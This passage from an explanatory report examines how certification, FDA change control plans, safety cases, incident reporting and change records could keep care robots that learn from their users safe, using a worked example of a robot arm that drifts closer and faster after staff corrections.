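Carla would still have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, which is difficult if the robot has overwritten its old weights. Once she has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not, the court must presume the robot was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep a history of each robot's objective for much longer than the one year that machinery law requires for safety decisions.

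## How certification could cover a changing objective

A certificate for a robot normally means that a testing organisation examined a sample and found it met a named standard. The organisation may also visit the factory to check that new units match the sample. This works well for a product like a toaster, because new units behave like the sample and will still do so a year later. Robots that learn from their users can leave the factory identical and each have a different objective a year later, none of which the organisation has tested.

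Test results about the battery's fire resistance and the motors' maximum force stay valid, because learning can't change either. Results about behaviour may not stay valid, because a small change in an objective can cause a sudden change in what the robot does. A tester who tried the tea robot only with weights of 5 and 4.5 on distance would not have found out that it switches to the direct path when the weight drops below 4.

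Medical regulators have more experience with this problem. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes traditional approval as designed for a "frozen artifact". A regulator can authorise either only the version it examined or an algorithm that keeps adapting. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) calls this choice the update problem. Authorising only fixed versions is easier to justify, but it severely limits how much patients can benefit from the algorithm's learning. In a care home, people like Ben, who needs his cup closer than the factory setting, would lose that benefit.

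### What the robot standards cover

| Standard | Robots covered | Main exclusions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Healthcare, service and consumer robots | New edition in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and commercial use | Industrial and medical uses | 2014 edition; replacement awaiting approval in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must balance actively | Homes, rehabilitation and other non-industrial settings | Committee draft in June 2026 |
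| UL 3300 | Service, information, education and entertainment robots | Robots that treat, steady or move people; industrial robots | Current edition published in April 2025 |

The public descriptions of these four standards include no requirement about learning after sale. Their detailed clauses may still restrict it indirectly, for example through rules on how reliable a stop function must be.

ISO 10218 does not cover care robots, although OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, notes in a summary of the previous edition that the standard's principles may be useful for other robots. The closest standard for care robots is ISO 13482. The draft of its new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, sets requirements for physical contact with people and adds information on functional safety (whether safety functions work when needed). ISO registered the draft for formal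 approval in July 2025.

The draft standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, would apply to many humanoids in warehouses. It defines dynamically stable robots as machines that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power, so cutting the power is not always a safe way to stop one. The draft covers misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee, which could arguably include bad teaching by users. But it applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for robots used elsewhere.

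UL 3300 began in 2020 as an outline for evaluating, among other things, a robot's mobility, fire and shock hazards, users and surroundings (UL, 2020). OSHA added it to its recognised test standards on 31 December 2025, according to UL Solutions' *Navigate robotics compliance standards and regulations*. IMPO's *Safety Group Gives First Certification to Customer-Facing Robot* reports that Simbe was the first company to get UL Solutions' certification for a mobile robot used in public. The current edition of UL 3300 excludes robots meant to treat people, move them or help them with instability in hospitals, care facilities or homes, according to ANSI's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025).

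ISO 13482 probably covers the tea robot, and UL 3300 may too. A two-legged robot that helps residents out of bed would be outside UL 3300 and ISO 25785-1, and outside ISO 13482 too if its use counted as medical. ISO is preparing *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a standard for requirements common to service and industrial robots, but it was still a working draft in June 2026 and also excludes medical devices. Sárosi found that key safety standards for humanoids lag behind the technology.

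### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has the most developed procedure for products that will change. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with a new device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without seeking authorisation again. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA's detailed but non-binding guidance, divides a plan into three parts, which the 2025 reissue keeps.

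A hypothetical robot guides a stroke patient's arm through exercises and helps less as she gets stronger. Its manufacturer would prepare the plan as follows.

1. Describe the changes. The robot may reduce its help from 60% of the force needed to no less than 20%, by at most 2 percentage points a session. The manufacturer says why, how often, whether software makes the change automatically, and whether it applies to every robot or only to one patient's. For changes that differ between patients, it must explain what justifies the difference.
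2. Write a test protocol. This covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and tell users. It fixes the pass marks beforehand and keeps test data separate from training data. If a change fails for a reason that the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't make the change.
3. Assess the impact. The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, how one affects another, and what happens if the robot makes all of them.

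The FDA recommends that changes be few, specific and testable by the manufacturer, and suggests firm boundaries for automatic ones. It also wants each modified device compared with both the original and the latest version. These comparisons would have stopped the steady decline in the simulation by Feng and colleagues, but they don't protect gains made by the versions in between.

Changes outside the plan usually need a new application, and so do planned changes that the manufacturer tests differently than planned. In one FDA example, software that recommends ventilator settings is later retrained for patients with a particular condition at certain sites. The manufacturer can release the update if it follows its protocol, but it must apply again if it has to judge the settings against a different reference than the protocol specifies, even though the plan listed the change.

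Users should learn about the changes too. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, advises manufacturers to summarise in the labelling each change, the evidence for it and how users will hear about it. For the rehabilitation robot, a short message before the session would help the patient more than a revised manual.

### Whether any plan covers individual users

The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic changes and for changes that differ between patients. It is unclear whether the agency has authorised a plan for a device that keeps adapting to each user.

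Few AI-enabled medical devices have a predetermined change control plan of any kind. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Only 72% of those plans had public information on all four elements studied, so a plan for personal adaptation might not appear in the public record. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, at 28 of 168 devices (about 17%).

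A medical device that learned from its user during treatment would at least be unusual. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the market as "locked", meaning that their algorithms couldn't change over time. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reported in October 2026 that marketed devices were still generally locked. Manufacturers can update a locked device under a plan for changes, as happened with Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the update had to meet the original device's accuracy targets. The updated version was also locked and did not learn from users during treatment.

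Some devices adjust themselves to each patient. AJMC (2025) describes a brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease that detects brain signals and adapts its treatment automatically. It resembles what the FDA calls a physiologic closed-loop controlled device, which uses sensor readings to keep a bodily quantity where it should be, as a thermostat does with temperature. A thermostat that turns on the heating hasn't changed its objective, but one that raised its target temperature in response to people's complaints would have.

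A change plan could suit a rehabilitation robot well, because a therapist can measure whether less help from the robot makes a patient stronger. Surgical technology may adopt such plans sooner. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, calls them a critical component of regulation, including for systems that learn continuously.

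The tea robot probably couldn't have an FDA plan, because serving drinks doesn't treat a disease and so wouldn't make it a medical device. Even if it were one, the plan could cover only changes intended to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. That might include bringing the cup within Ben's reach, but probably not speeding up the drinks round because staff are in a hurry.

A proposed reform would bring change plans into the EU's medical device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* warns that these plans cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate, and that anticipating them is often impossible for innovative devices. This limitation would be serious for a robot whose users can object to anything it does.

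### One care robot under four regimes

A testing organisation might certify a care robot whose arm passes residents at a distance of 0.8 metres and moves at 0.3 metres per second. Over the next three months, the robot learns from 200 corrections, 140 from staff who want to finish the drinks round sooner and 60 from residents. The arm now passes residents at 0.5 metres and moves at 0.45 metres per second.

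Each correction brought the arm an average of 1.5 millimetres closer, which nobody would notice. But if the arm swerved towards a resident, it would now reach her in 1.1 seconds, down from 2.7 before the corrections. Pang and colleagues measured typical reaction times of two to four seconds, so she probably no longer has time to push the arm away. The arm's kinetic energy has also more than doubled.

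Regulators could have certified this robot in four ways.

| What they certify | What the auditor sees | What the auditor misses | Who pays | Effect on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each version | Full tests of the next version | How the robot came to learn it | The maker, for every version | Learned settings may reveal a disability |
| Fixed safety limits only | Limits on speed and force, tested with the worst objectives | All changes within the limits | The maker, mostly once | Residents' data can stay in the home |
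| A range of changes | The range, its extremes and the test protocol | Changes that nobody foresaw | The maker, before sale and at each change | The maker keeps a history of changes |
| The update process | Procedures, sampled updates and monitoring data | Bad updates outside the sample | The maker, throughout the robot's life | Data may leave residents' rooms continuously |

The maker pays first in every case, but would pass much of the cost on to care homes and residents through higher prices or subscriptions.

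Certifying each version gives the strongest evidence about the robot in use. If one round of tests took two days, testing after every correction would take 400 days. The maker could combine a month's corrections into one version, but Ben would wait up to a month for a cup he can reach. Many makers would probably stop their robots from learning instead. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost of reassessment already leads medical device makers to sell static models.

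If the testing organisation had certified only a speed limit of 0.5 metres per second and a limit on force, the robot would still comply after 200 corrections. That might be acceptable if contact at the maximum speed couldn't injure a frail resident. But the certificate wouldn't protect residents from being frightened, or from knocking hot tea into their laps when startled. It also wouldn't distinguish a robot that learned from residents from one that learned from hurried staff.

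A range approved in advance could catch the change earlier. Suppose the robot may pass no closer than 0.6 metres and move no faster than 0.4 metres per second. If every correction had the same effect, the robot would stay inside both limits for 133 corrections. By then, the arm could reach a resident in about 1.5 seconds, which is still too little time for most people. The approved range therefore needs a rule for the combination, such as

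distance ÷ speed ≥ 2 seconds

Under this rule, the arm would have to stop learning after 66 corrections, at a distance of 0.70 metres and a speed of 0.35 metres per second. A maker could arrive at such a rule by following the FDA's advice to assess the cumulative impact of changes, but could easily miss it by testing distance and speed separately.

An audit of the update process is the most likely to reveal that 70% of the corrections came from staff, provided the auditor asks where they came from. But the auditor depends on the maker between visits. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds the same problem at the FDA, where monitoring after authorisation is weaker than review before it and relies heavily on manufacturers' own reports. Staff cuts of about 15% have raised further doubts about the agency's capacity. Continuous monitoring also ends if the maker goes bankrupt,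 so a certificate that relies on it should require the robot to stop learning when nobody is monitoring it.

The best arrangement for this robot would combine three of the regimes. An outside organisation would certify the fixed limits, since they still protect people if every later check fails. Changes in speed and distance could take effect within an approved range. Auditors would periodically examine the update process for patterns such as the staff's share of corrections. Full certification of a new version would be worthwhile when the maker wants to change the fixed limits.

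### Safety cases that change with the robot

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the care robot, one claim might be that a resident has time to react before a swerving arm reaches her. The evidence would be the arm's distance and speed, and how quickly residents respond in tests. A safety case written before sale would give the distance as 0.8 metres and the speed as 0.3 metres per second, but those figures would soon be out of date.

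To keep the certification current, the maker could link each safety claim to a number that the robot measures and decide in advance what happens if that number crosses a threshold. For example, if the time to contact fell below two seconds, the robot would return to its last acceptable objective and request a review. The maker would also have to revise the claim if the people around the robot changed. Two seconds may be enough for one resident but not for a new resident with slower reactions, even if the robot's objective stays the same.

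AEGIS, a system Afdideh and colleagues developed for medical software, gives each retrained version one of four verdicts: approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection. It can also raise a separate alarm about the version already in use. The researchers tested it on a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and deliberately altered some of the data to trigger different verdicts.

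| Data given to the system | Sepsis cases the new version detected | Verdict on the new version | Alarm about the version in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a second hospital | 80.9% | Conditional approval | No |
| Clean batch, but training data mixed across hospitals | 70.2% | Clinical review | No |
| A small batch with extreme values | 69.7% | Approval | Yes |
| A large corrupted batch | 42.8% | Rejection | Yes |

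The second row shows the value of a fixed reference. The new version was above the 66% minimum, but it was 2.1 percentage points below the original model's 72.3%, more than the allowed drop of 1.5. Oddly, the version in the third row detected even fewer cases and still received approval. An auditor would therefore need to check how the system applies its thresholds as well as whether they are sensible.

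The separate alarm would be useful for robots because rejecting a bad update doesn't make the current version safe. The current version could fail if, for example, a care home rearranged its furniture. In the last row, the old version was failing and no new version was acceptable. A robot in that position should stop the affected task and let a person do it.

AEGIS would be harder to use for a single robot. In a test with real data from two hospitals, its drift detector raised no false alarms and recognised every change of hospital when it had batches of at least 500 patients, but a robot in a private home may serve only one person. It also detects only changes in the incoming data, and a resident may change her mind about what she wants while the room stays the same. Afdideh and colleagues leave this kind of change, called concept drift, for future work.

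### Reporting incidents before anyone is hurt

After 200 corrections, the care robot may have come much closer to residents without touching anyone. A system that collects only injury reports would have no record of this.

The FDA's database of adverse events can't capture gradual loss of performance, because that doesn't count as an adverse event. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about 823 AI devices, which judged the system insufficient for assessing the devices' safety and effectiveness.

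Robot makers could report warning signs as well as injuries. These might include how often the safety filter steps in and how often residents press the stop button or push the arm away. If the filter stepped in twice per 1,000 trips at first and nine times per 1,000 after three months, an investigator would have a reason to examine the objective before an accident. Fewer pushes could mean that the robot has improved or that the resident has given up on correcting it.

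An incident report should identify the objective the robot was using at the time. The FDA asks makers how they will track adverse events for different updates, but a software version number does not identify the objective when 50 robots with the same software have learned 50 different ones. Investigators should also examine incidents separately for different groups of residents, such as those who use wheelchairs.

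### The record of one change

Under the two-second rule, correction 66 would be the last the care robot could accept. The table shows a possible record of that change, with invented weights.

| Evidence | Example entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the feedback | Staff member 14, by pushing the arm during the afternoon round | Whether this person may teach the robot, and who bears the risk |
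| Old and new objective | Weight on distance 4.42 to 4.41; penalty per second 1.16 to 1.17 | Whether the change was within the approved range |
| Tests run | Time to contact 2.01 seconds; no loss in stopping tests; results for the original and previous versions attached | Whether the robot met pass marks set beforehand |
| Who approved it | Care manager, after a software check | Whether the approver had authority and saw the results |
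| How to reverse it | Restore objective 65; review later corrections that depended on it | Whether staff can undo the change, and how quickly |

The record should include the full objective as well as the two numbers that changed, and identify the safety filter and the model that detects people. It should also include rejected changes. If staff make correction 67 every afternoon and the robot rejects it every night, the care home may have too few workers for the round.

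If a second AI model approves changes, the auditor needs evidence that the model's judgement is reliable. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI models as judges. Thirteen had no validation by human experts, and the others used a median of three experts. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how to evaluate such a supervising model but doesn't say what evidence a change chosen by that model would need.

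The maker also has to decide how long to keep the records. The FDA's 2024 guidance cites a rule requiring medical device makers to keep theirs for the device's expected life, and for at least two years after release. A similar period would suit a care robot.

Years of corrections reveal when a resident drinks, how far she can reach and whether her tremor is getting worse. The maker can reduce the privacy risk by storing codes instead of names and leaving the list that matches them with the care home. An auditor could then see that staff gave 140 corrections and residents gave 60 without learning who they were. Codes offer less protection in a private home, where people know whose robot it is. There, the maker could keep the detailed log on the robot and collect only test results and warnings, unless the resident agreed to share more or an accident required an investigation.
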